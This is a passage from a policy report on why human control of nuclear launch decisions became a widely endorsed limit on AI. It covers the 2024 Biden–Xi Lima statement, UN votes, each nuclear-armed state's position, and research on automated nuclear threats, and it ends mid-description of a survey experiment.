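# Why human control of nuclear launch became the most widely endorsed AI red line

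## The pledge and the decision it covers

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation is from the White House account of the meeting, and the newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

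The Lima sentence is the plainest example of a commitment that a number of governments have made, in varying words, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever else they do with artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, "the pledge" means that commitment.

Nine states possess nuclear weapons and are usually called nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of these weapons, recognises only five of them as "nuclear-weapon states": the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists the other four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, as outside the treaty.

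### The machinery behind a launch

A leader cannot fire a nuclear weapon without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack, support the decision and carry launch orders. The American system has over 250 components, from satellites and airborne command posts to ordinary phone lines (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). It must meet two competing demands: forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Automation tends to help with the first demand and to raise worries about the second.

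Nuclear command systems differ from country to country. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the United States and Russia run vast Cold War systems under a single decision-maker, while China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan give authority to councils under their prime ministers. Secrecy surrounds all of these systems, but researchers know the American procedure best, so accounts of a nuclear launch tend to describe an American one.

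### Informing, deciding, executing

A launch decision has three stages. People and machines inform the leader, the leader decides, and the forces carry out the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the American sequence from public documents and interviews with former officials.

Informing the president starts with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it lifts off. Ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where teams judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. Ground radars provide a check based on a different physical principle, though they may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch. If the teams are confident enough, officers bring the president into an emergency conference. There the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military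 command responsible for nuclear forces, would probably describe the strike options. Planners prepare these in advance, and a military aide who is always near the president carries them in a "black book".

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order. The difficulty is that the president might have to decide very quickly. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detection and the launch itself would use up some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose.

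That deadline applies only to a president who wants to respond before the incoming warheads land. The president may instead wait, since missiles on submarines might survive the attack. In a war or a crisis, the president may also be the first to raise the use of nuclear weapons, and would then have much longer to think.

To execute a launch order, the president first proves their identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and crews in launch centres and submarines compare its codes with codes from their own safes. The command centre could send the message within a minute. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive it, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch. People are involved at every step, but not all of them can block a launch by refusing. Five two-officer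 crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch.

AI here means software that learns from data to recognise patterns or propose actions, and it could be used at any of these stages. At the informing stage, Saltini and colleagues describe systems that merge satellite and radar data, tell warheads from decoys, and rewrite or re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives. At the executing stage, software already composes the authenticated launch message once a human has decided, and AI could route that message through a network under attack. The Lima sentence rules out only the use of AI at the deciding stage, which would give a machine authority to order the launch.

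A pledge about deciding therefore leaves informing and executing open. (Some texts reach further. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2022 American, British and French paper that also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision.)

The people who execute a launch order are also expected to question it, so their work should not be handed to a machine as if it were clerical. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that if a president calls the command centre out of the blue and asks for a nuclear strike, whoever takes the call has a duty to ask what is happening and why, and that service members must refuse an illegal order. Software that turned a valid code straight into a launch would preserve the human decision but remove everyone in a position to question it.

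Accounts differ on how much AI is already used to inform decisions. Participants in a workshop run by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that militaries already use it in parts of NC3, mainly for early warning and signals processing. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general whose view deserves weight, but part of the disagreement is probably about whether a sensor that feeds NC3 counts as part of it. The situation has also changed since 2025. In March 2026 the STRATCOM commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control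 to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

### Degrees of human control

Human control ought to mean that a person has real power to decide and to refuse. Official texts seldom specify how much power that person should have, or at which stage. Su and colleagues observe that each country understands the term in its own way, and that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight.

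"Human control" can mean at least three different arrangements. In the strictest, nothing happens until a person acts. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" describes this arrangement, in which the weapon system requires an operator to select the target and authorise the attack. In a looser arrangement, which specialists call having a human "on the loop", the process runs by itself but a person can stop it. In the third, a person must approve a machine's recommendation but has no means of checking it. The standard vocabulary has no separate word for this last case, which formally counts as "in the loop" because the machine cannot proceed without the approval.

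Officials do not always distinguish between these. The War Zone's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officers discussing AI in NC3 said humans would always need to be in "or at least on" the loop. The officers also said a machine alone would never be in a position to decide on nuclear use. These two assurances would conflict if "at least on the loop" applied to launch itself, because a process that continues until somebody halts it can end in a launch that nobody chose.

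Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". In a hypothetical case, a leader has the same six minutes. Software has merged the satellite data, rated an attack as near certain, and recommended only one response, which is to launch the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads reach them.

Two launch systems can both include a human who could prevent the launch, yet have opposite outcomes when that person doesn't respond. If a person has to act before anything happens, nothing is launched when the leader freezes, faints or cannot get to a phone within the six minutes. If the person can only stop a process that is already running, the missiles launch unless someone finds the leader, explains the situation and gets a "no" in that time.

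If the leader approves a launch, a considered yes and a reflexive one look identical from outside. Each produces a valid code, an authentic order and a human decision that satisfies the Lima sentence. The difference is in what the leader could have found out first. Knight-Boyle points out that a president might decide before ground radars could confirm what the satellites reported. There may be nobody in the conference who can explain why the software reported an attack, because with many AI models even experts find it hard to trace how the inputs produced the conclusion. The leader may also not know that waiting is an option, since the screen does not offer it. A leader facing all three problems has full power to approve the launch but very little basis for refusing.

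A fair objection is that none of this requires AI. Reagan's six-minute window dates from the Cold War, and presidents have always depended on menus of options written by others. When Jimmy Carter complained that the black book was too dense, planners shortened it to a version that a later military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. AI might even help, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that faster detection could give leaders more time.

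The objection is right about the history, but AI does add to the old problem. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, because it entered through an ordinary intelligence system well outside NC3. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about outputs that people have time to validate than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that no human can check. A leader with six minutes to decide would be relying on the second kind, and a pledge that a human will decide doesn't change that.

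### What kind of promise it is

Advocates describe the pledge as both a red line for AI and a norm. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states or other bodies rule out regardless of the benefit. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. One government can announce a red line, but a norm exists only if other governments come to expect the behaviour and object when a state departs from it. Many endorsements therefore show that a red line is popular but only suggest that a norm exists.

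The Lima sentence is a political statement and is not legally binding. Two leaders agreed on it, but no legislature ratified it, and either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

A UN General Assembly resolution includes more states and leaves a public record of how each voted, but on questions like this the Assembly can only recommend action, not require it. Resolution 80/23 of December 2025 calls for national policies that keep AI-enabled nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) under human control. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

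A treaty binds the states that join it for as long as it lasts. New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. No treaty has ever required human control of nuclear launch, and Cortino and Murphy confirm that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

### Why rivals could agree on it

Governments that agree on little else about AI have accepted that humans should control nuclear launch. The usual explanation has three parts, and evidence could disprove any of them.

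On this account, nuclear states gave up nothing they planned to do. Sullivan came close to saying this when he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand its weapons over to AI. But he was speaking for one of the two parties, and outsiders cannot see secret plans. A real programme to automate launch, past or present, would count against the claim.

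Another part of the explanation is that the pledge restated existing doctrine. Readers can test this by comparing the pledge with each state's earlier doctrine. A state whose doctrine did not already require human control of nuclear launch would have made a new commitment.

False alarms did happen during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service relays analysts' point that the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times. These alarms supposedly made the rule intuitive, so nobody had to argue for it. It is harder to establish that they persuaded anyone, which would take evidence that officers and diplomats based their support for the rule on them.

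If all of this is true, the states gave up very little by making the pledge. A sceptic would say that they gave up nothing and that the pledge binds nobody. Sullivan called human control "a good place to start", but that defends the pledge only if further commitments follow, such as limits on AI in the two steps the Lima sentence left out, informing the decision and executing it.

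## How widely the pledge is endorsed, compared with other proposed limits on AI

Measured by UN votes, the pledge is not the most widely endorsed limit on AI. Resolutions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person selecting them, get about 45 more votes in the General Assembly than the resolution on AI in nuclear command. The case for the pledge is much stronger if the measure is support among the nine states that have nuclear weapons, since seven have made it in some form, or agreement between rivals, since the United States and China made it together. Support among experts and the public is another possible measure, but it is the hardest to assess.

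### Counting states

The text on this subject endorsed by the most states is the Blueprint for Action, which is not legally binding. States endorsed it in Seoul in September 2024, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Lee put the number at about 60 in the Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Singapore research school RSIS (2025) counted more than 60.

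News coverage overstated the Blueprint's focus on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described it as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint itself, has 20 numbered paragraphs, and the nuclear commitment is the second half of paragraph five. It calls keeping humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions "especially crucial". Most of the rest concerns legal reviews, data, training and testing. The 60 states that endorsed the Blueprint accepted the nuclear clause, but they may have joined for other provisions. Likewise, the 40 or so countries that attended without endorsing the text may not have objected to the nuclear clause, since they were declining the whole document.

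Support for the summits is not obviously growing. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 endorsers of the outcome document after the 2026 meeting in A Coruña, including France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan but not the United States or China. More states may have joined since. Despite the American absence, the Trump administration repeated the nuclear commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association.

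The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command received more support, with 118 votes in favour. The five nuclear-weapon states and India all opposed it or abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes the same of the nuclear powers generally. All six states have made the pledge elsewhere, and adding them to the 118 gives at least 124 that have backed human control in some form.

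Proposed limits on autonomous weapons still have wider support than the pledge, as the UN General Assembly's votes since 2023 show. The vote figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and two UN press releases, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 figures come from *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

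| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | States' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2023, General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| December 2024, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York during 2025 |
| December 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Work on the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" |
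| 29 October 2026, probably First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The 2026 figure first circulated in a headline from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Excélsior and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) give the same total and attribute the vote to the General Assembly. However, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn and the full Assembly votes again in December, so a vote in late October was probably the committee's.

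None of these resolutions forbids anything. The 2024 text did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch. States find it much easier to vote for more talks than for a limit, and support fell when the request became firmer. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The convention works by consensus, so any one country could have blocked a deal. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the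 meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

About 100 states is fewer than the 118 that voted for human control of nuclear systems. But the 100 were among the 128 members of a treaty, and the 118 were among the 193 members of the General Assembly, so the comparison doesn't show that the nuclear limit has wider support. It does suggest that limits on autonomous weapons lead partly because the resolutions on them have asked for little.

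### What each nuclear-armed state has said

Only the nine nuclear-armed states could break the pledge. Any other state that endorses human control of nuclear launch gives up nothing itself and is asking those nine to accept a limit. The number of nuclear-armed states that have made the pledge therefore measures its reach better than the number of all states that approve of it.

The table below gives each country's clearest or latest position. Most of the wordings come from the Arms Control Association fact sheet, which describes the result as a "broad but loose consensus". China's wording comes from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and India's comes from a report in News India Times (2026).

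| State | Date | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 November 2024 | With China: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | White House |
| | May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions | Arms Control Association |
| China | 16 November 2024 | The same sentence, with the United States | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
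| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Arms Control Association |
| United Kingdom | August 2022, September 2024 | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (joint paper, then Seoul Blueprint) | Arms Control Association |
| France | August 2022, September 2024 | The same two texts; France's 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference recalls the first | Arms Control Association |
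| India | 19 October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | News India Times |
| Pakistan | September 2024 | Endorsed the Seoul Blueprint; in a later UN submission, "supports" human control of nuclear use | Arms Control Association |
| Israel | None | Silence | No entry in the Arms Control Association fact sheet |
| North Korea | None | Silence | No entry in the Arms Control Association fact sheet |

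The seven states have made different commitments. The American, British and French commitments extend to informing and executing the decision, while the Lima sentence and the Indian statement cover only the decision itself. Russia describes what it says it already does, and its phrase "a decisive role" for human judgement leaves room for a machine to play some other role. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China says that humans must take ultimate responsibility for "all relevant weapons systems", but this broad statement doesn't mention nuclear launch. The joint statement with Biden is therefore China's only specific commitment on the list.

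In its UN submission, Pakistan noted that some states have committed to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, supported the principle, and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Read strictly, that term covers five states and Pakistan isn't one of them, so Pakistan was asking others to make the commitment. Its endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint is better evidence that it accepts the rule for itself.

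India's wording has changed over the past year. When India explained its abstention on the nuclear resolution in November 2025, it said its position was that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025)). It used "would" again at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026 (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India* (2026)). The Arms Control Association quotes the foreign secretary as saying there that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which does not match the text India published. The quoted wording would cover much more than launch, including where to move warheads and when to raise the alert level.

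Then, on 19 October 2026, the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told the First Committee that India espouses "the principle" that humans "should" make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The earlier "would" described India's own intentions, while "should" applies to every nuclear-armed state. The change may only reflect a drafter's choice, but it brings India closer to supporting a norm. Tewari also said India was ready to turn some of its commitments into multilateral legal arrangements. According to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*, that offer covered India's promises not to use nuclear weapons first and not to use them against states without any, but not human control.

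Israel and North Korea both voted against the nuclear resolution, but their votes are very weak evidence of what either would do with launch authority. The United States, the United Kingdom and France also voted against it, years after they had pledged to keep nuclear launch under human control.

### Agreement between rivals

The Lima statement carries more weight than separate national statements because two rivals accepted the same sentence on the same day. India, Pakistan and Russia each made their statements separately, and similar statements from seven governments do not by themselves show that those governments agreed with one another.

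Both governments also reported the pledge in almost the same words. In the American account, the two leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision. The first Chinese account, which the foreign ministry posted the next morning, uses "stress" instead. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed". The rest of the English sentence is identical in all three accounts.

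The American and Chinese accounts match more closely on the nuclear sentence than elsewhere. According to the Chinese account, Biden said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, but the American account leaves this out. Even on military AI, the first Chinese account omits the leaders' call for prudence, which appears in the American account and the second Chinese one. Diplomats had presumably agreed on the nuclear sentence beforehand.

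China's acceptance was recent. In the summer of 2024 the White House disclosed that Beijing had refused to commit to keeping the decision in human hands, and in September China did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint. It had endorsed the more modest text from the first REAIM summit in 2023, so it wasn't avoiding all military AI declarations. When a reporter at Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing and said only that the two sides "did not have this agreement" at their previous summit in Woodside, California, and now did (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). One possible reason is that the Lima sentence is less demanding. It omits the Seoul language about informing and executing, and it came without the Blueprint's other 19 paragraphs.

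Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance the incoming Trump administration would keep the commitment. The administration did keep it in its May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US treasury secretary described an unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

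American support for action on autonomous weapons did not last in the same way. When the First Committee voted on the subject in November 2023, five states voted against and eight abstained, and the United States was in neither group. By December 2025 it was voting no, along with Russia, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained, so at most four of the nine nuclear-armed states were in favour.

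Several of the most important rival powers agree in opposing limits on autonomous weapons. China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that Beijing is deliberately ambiguous, because it says it favours a binding agreement once conditions have matured.

### Experts and the public

Experts called for the nuclear limit before most governments committed to it. In January 2021, more than a year before any of the commitments in the table, a US national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The limit remains popular among specialists and diplomats. At UN discussions in Geneva in 2026, many participants stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military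 Domain*.

That shows support, but not more support than other limits have. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched in September 2025, doesn't show this either. It asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and its organisers give nuclear command as one of several examples, along with autonomous weapons. Signatories endorsed the idea of red lines, but their signatures don't show which line they cared about most or whether they would have signed a shorter list.

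Calls to halt superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, also have prominent supporters. An open statement from October 2025 asks for a prohibition until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban. The US government disagrees, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. However many signatures a ban collects, it cannot match the nuclear pledge's agreement between rivals while the US, the leading AI power, rejects it outright.

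Public opinion could rank these limits only if a pollster asked the same people about all of them in similar words. Almost everyone would presumably say no if asked whether a computer should be able to start a nuclear war, but many of the same people might say yes if asked whether AI should help officers check a missile warning, and both questions are about AI in nuclear command. If one survey found a large majority on launch and another found a smaller one on drones, the gap would mostly reflect the different questions. Without a like-for-like comparison, the description "most widely endorsed" should not rest on public support, and it rests instead on the seven nuclear-armed states and on Lima.

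### Why this limit was easier to accept

The United States made the nuclear pledge and opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia has done much the same. A general attitude to AI can't explain why a country would accept one limit and oppose another, so the reason must be a difference between the limits themselves.

One difference is that only nine governments have to keep the nuclear pledge, and two of their leaders were able to agree on a sentence about it in Lima. A rule on autonomous weapons would have to cover every army that can build or buy them, and campaigners quoted by Excélsior warn that these weapons are relatively cheap to make and could multiply quickly. But having few parties doesn't guarantee agreement. Only a few companies, in even fewer countries, are close to the frontier of AI, and the governments of those countries have not agreed to halt the development of superintelligence.

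The forbidden act is also unusually clear in the nuclear case. Ordering a launch is a single act, and every nuclear-armed state knows whose job it is. Autonomous weapons are much harder to define. Human Rights Watch describes them as systems that apply force to targets based on sensor data rather than human input, which covers very different machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban only two kinds, those whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control and those that target human beings. States that favour "human control" would still have to argue about which weapons fail to meet that standard. To limit superintelligence, they would first have to agree on how to recognise it.

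Clarity does not fully explain the pledge's wide support, however. About 60 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, signed the Seoul wording, which requires human control of everything "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. There is no agreement on which software that includes, and some governments may have found the vagueness convenient.

Nobody has asked for inspection either. The Lima statement includes no way to check compliance, and the Blueprint offers discussions and exchanges of good practice. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce the principle. This must have helped the pledge win support, since states guard few secrets more closely than how their nuclear command works. A halt on superintelligence, by contrast, would mean little unless outsiders could check what companies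 were training. But the United States and Russia voted against the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2025 and 2026 even though these asked mainly for reports, consultations and negotiations. They objected to where the talks might lead. An American delegate said a related resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

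Differences in endorsement best match differences in what a state would lose by agreeing. Armed forces in Ukraine and the Middle East already use technology that automates some military functions, and activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places. Countries with such technology are reluctant to accept limits on it, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and in October 2026 Washington proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. A halt to superintelligence would stop companies from finishing a product they are racing to build. Human control of nuclear launch takes no product off the market, and no army is known to use a machine that makes the launch decision. This doesn't show whether any nuclear-armed state ever wanted one.

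## Did nuclear states give up anything they planned to do?

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union considered deploying a fully automatic system that would make the launch decision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*, which draws on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. The claim that nuclear states gave up nothing can therefore only mean that no state that made the pledge was planning at the time to let a machine decide on a launch. An approved programme for automated launch would disprove that claim, but a study would not, because military staffs study many things that their governments never approve.

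### The evidence about plans

The best-known evidence is Sullivan's answer in Lima to a reporter who asked how imminent a threat the agreement addressed. According to the White House transcript, he said he was "not saying someone was imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons" to AI.

Sullivan did not say that nobody would ever hand the launch decision to a machine. The question used the word "imminent", and he answered on those terms. The "long-term strategic risk" he went on to name was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" to do with either technology, not that a machine would take over the launch decision. His answer is good evidence that the American government knew of no plan in either country that was close to completion, but not evidence of what either country might want in ten years.

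Other American officials have been blunter. In September 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, responded to an article arguing that the United States needed an automated nuclear response by saying, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He said that nobody in the Defense Department was keener on AI than he was, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. Six years later, Shanahan reported no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but warned that states would become more likely to do so if they reached no agreements and formed no norms. He also quoted General Anthony Cotton, the head of STRATCOM, who promised in Senate testimony in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and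 accountability vested in humans".

Officials have an obvious reason to give such assurances, but even a critic who wanted more automation could see that the government was not planning it. That critic was Adam Lowther, who co-wrote the article that Shanahan was answering. Replying to the backlash in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) argued that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies "that current leaders confidently suggest will never happen".

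The lack of a plan also has a plausible explanation. Interviewed for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that the United States probably wouldn't build such a system because it is confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A country that can retaliate later has less need to react within minutes.

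None of this can rule out a secret plan. Nearly all the testimony is American, and a government that was automating its launch system might well lie about it. A government's silence is decent evidence that it isn't building an automatic system to frighten an opponent, because it would have to announce such a system for the threat to work. But a state that only wanted to be sure of retaliating after its leaders had died could build one quietly.

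Russia is the hard case because it inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. The system was designed to detect a nuclear explosion and the loss of the country's leaders, and then leave three officers in a bunker to send the launch signal. Field mentions reports that it is still in place. If the officers are free to refuse, a human still decides and Perimeter fits the pledge. If they must act on whatever the sensors report, a machine has in effect decided. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, governments have no agreed definitions that would settle whether Perimeter fits the pledge.

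On the public record, the claim holds for the United States and probably for China, although the evidence for China is largely a statement by an American official. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether it holds for Russia.

### A promise that leaves leaders in charge

The promise was also easy to make because it left the people who made it in charge. An American president can order a launch alone, so a pledge that humans will decide means, in practice, that the president will keep deciding. Arms control usually requires leaders to give up some weapons, but this pledge only rules out AI as a possible rival to their own authority.

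Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, another political scientist, suggest in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that leaders may be reluctant to automate a launch partly because they would lose personal control. They offer this as a reasonable assumption and give no evidence about any particular leader.

Leaders have not always kept launch authority to themselves. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025), presumably because they worried that an attack might kill them or cut them off before they could give an order. A machine could also launch in their place, and if it acted only after the leader's death, the leader would give up no control while alive. It might even extend the leader's power by carrying out instructions left behind, so an autocrat who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine to them. A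 leader's interest in keeping control is therefore a good reason never to let software overrule them during a crisis, but a much weaker reason to reject software that would act for them when they cannot.

Leaders may instead have made the pledge because they thought automated launch was dangerous. There is some American evidence for this. Well before Lima, Sullivan announced in a speech that the White House would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, as reported in the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. A president who cared only about his own authority would have had no reason to seek such an accord, since a Chinese or Russian machine could not take that authority from him. But such a machine could start a war by mistake, which is a reason to want other countries to make the promise too.

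The wording of the pledges also gives some clues about the governments' motives. A leader guarding his authority would need no more than the narrow Lima sentence, while the broader American, British and French texts fit better with a fear of machine error. But a government worried about rash launches in general might also have required a second person to agree with the president, and none of the pledges does that.

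Both motives probably contributed, and they don't conflict. Prudence is the better documented motive for the United States. Neither is documented for China, which had refused the commitment only months before Lima.

### What a state can lose without having a plan

States that pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launch could have given up something even if none of them planned to automate it, because circumstances may change and they might later want that choice. The value of keeping a choice open is called its option value. The pledge gave up option value only if there is some situation in which a state would be better off with an automated system than without one.

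The strategist Thomas Schelling described in the 1960s why a nuclear threat can fail. Suppose that two states can each destroy the other even after being attacked, and one threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the other backs down. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so a rational leader would not do it. The other state knows that the leader remains free to reconsider, so it ignores the threat.

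Schelling's answer was for the leader to give up some of that freedom. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other has little reason to believe him, since both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, both become more likely to fall by accident, and his partner may give in to stop him. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can do what political scientists call tying one's hands by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

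Even without computers, a state can make it harder for itself to back down from a nuclear threat. It can let junior commanders launch on their own authority, keep its missiles on high alert, or make the threat so publicly that backing down would humiliate its leader. But somebody still has to choose to launch, and the opponent can hope that this person will refuse. An automatic threat can be more believable than a human one because the system would apply its rule whether or not launching still made sense.

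A nuclear threat can deter even when the target thinks a launch is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing a red line is worth 10 to the target and a nuclear strike would be a loss of 1,000. The target should cross if it thinks the chance of a launch is below 1%, because its expected loss is then less than 10. If it is certain the enemy leader will back down, it will cross. But if it thinks there is even a 2% chance that an automatic system is switched on and will fire, its expected loss is 20 and it should not cross. The state making the threat runs the same 2% risk of starting a nuclear war, and its leader may be unable to stop a launch even if nobody wants it by then.

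Automation still leaves some choices to people, who must design the system and switch it on, and may keep a way to switch it off. If they keep an off switch, the opponent can hope they will use it, which weakens the threat.

A state that has promised to defend its allies might want an automatic nuclear response as much as an aggressor would. The United States has made such a promise, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that it would trade New York for Paris. In theory, an automatic response would remove that doubt, so the option the United States gave up at Lima was relevant to a problem it has had for decades.

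### Testing automatic threats on British voters and MPs

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schelling's logic can't be checked against history. Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with survey experiments instead. They asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

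The researchers then varied who would carry out the threat. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch a weapon as soon as early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

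Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, which measures how credible the threat is. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measures how well the threat works. Members of the public in each study saw one of the two versions. Because there were so few MPs, each saw both, in random order.

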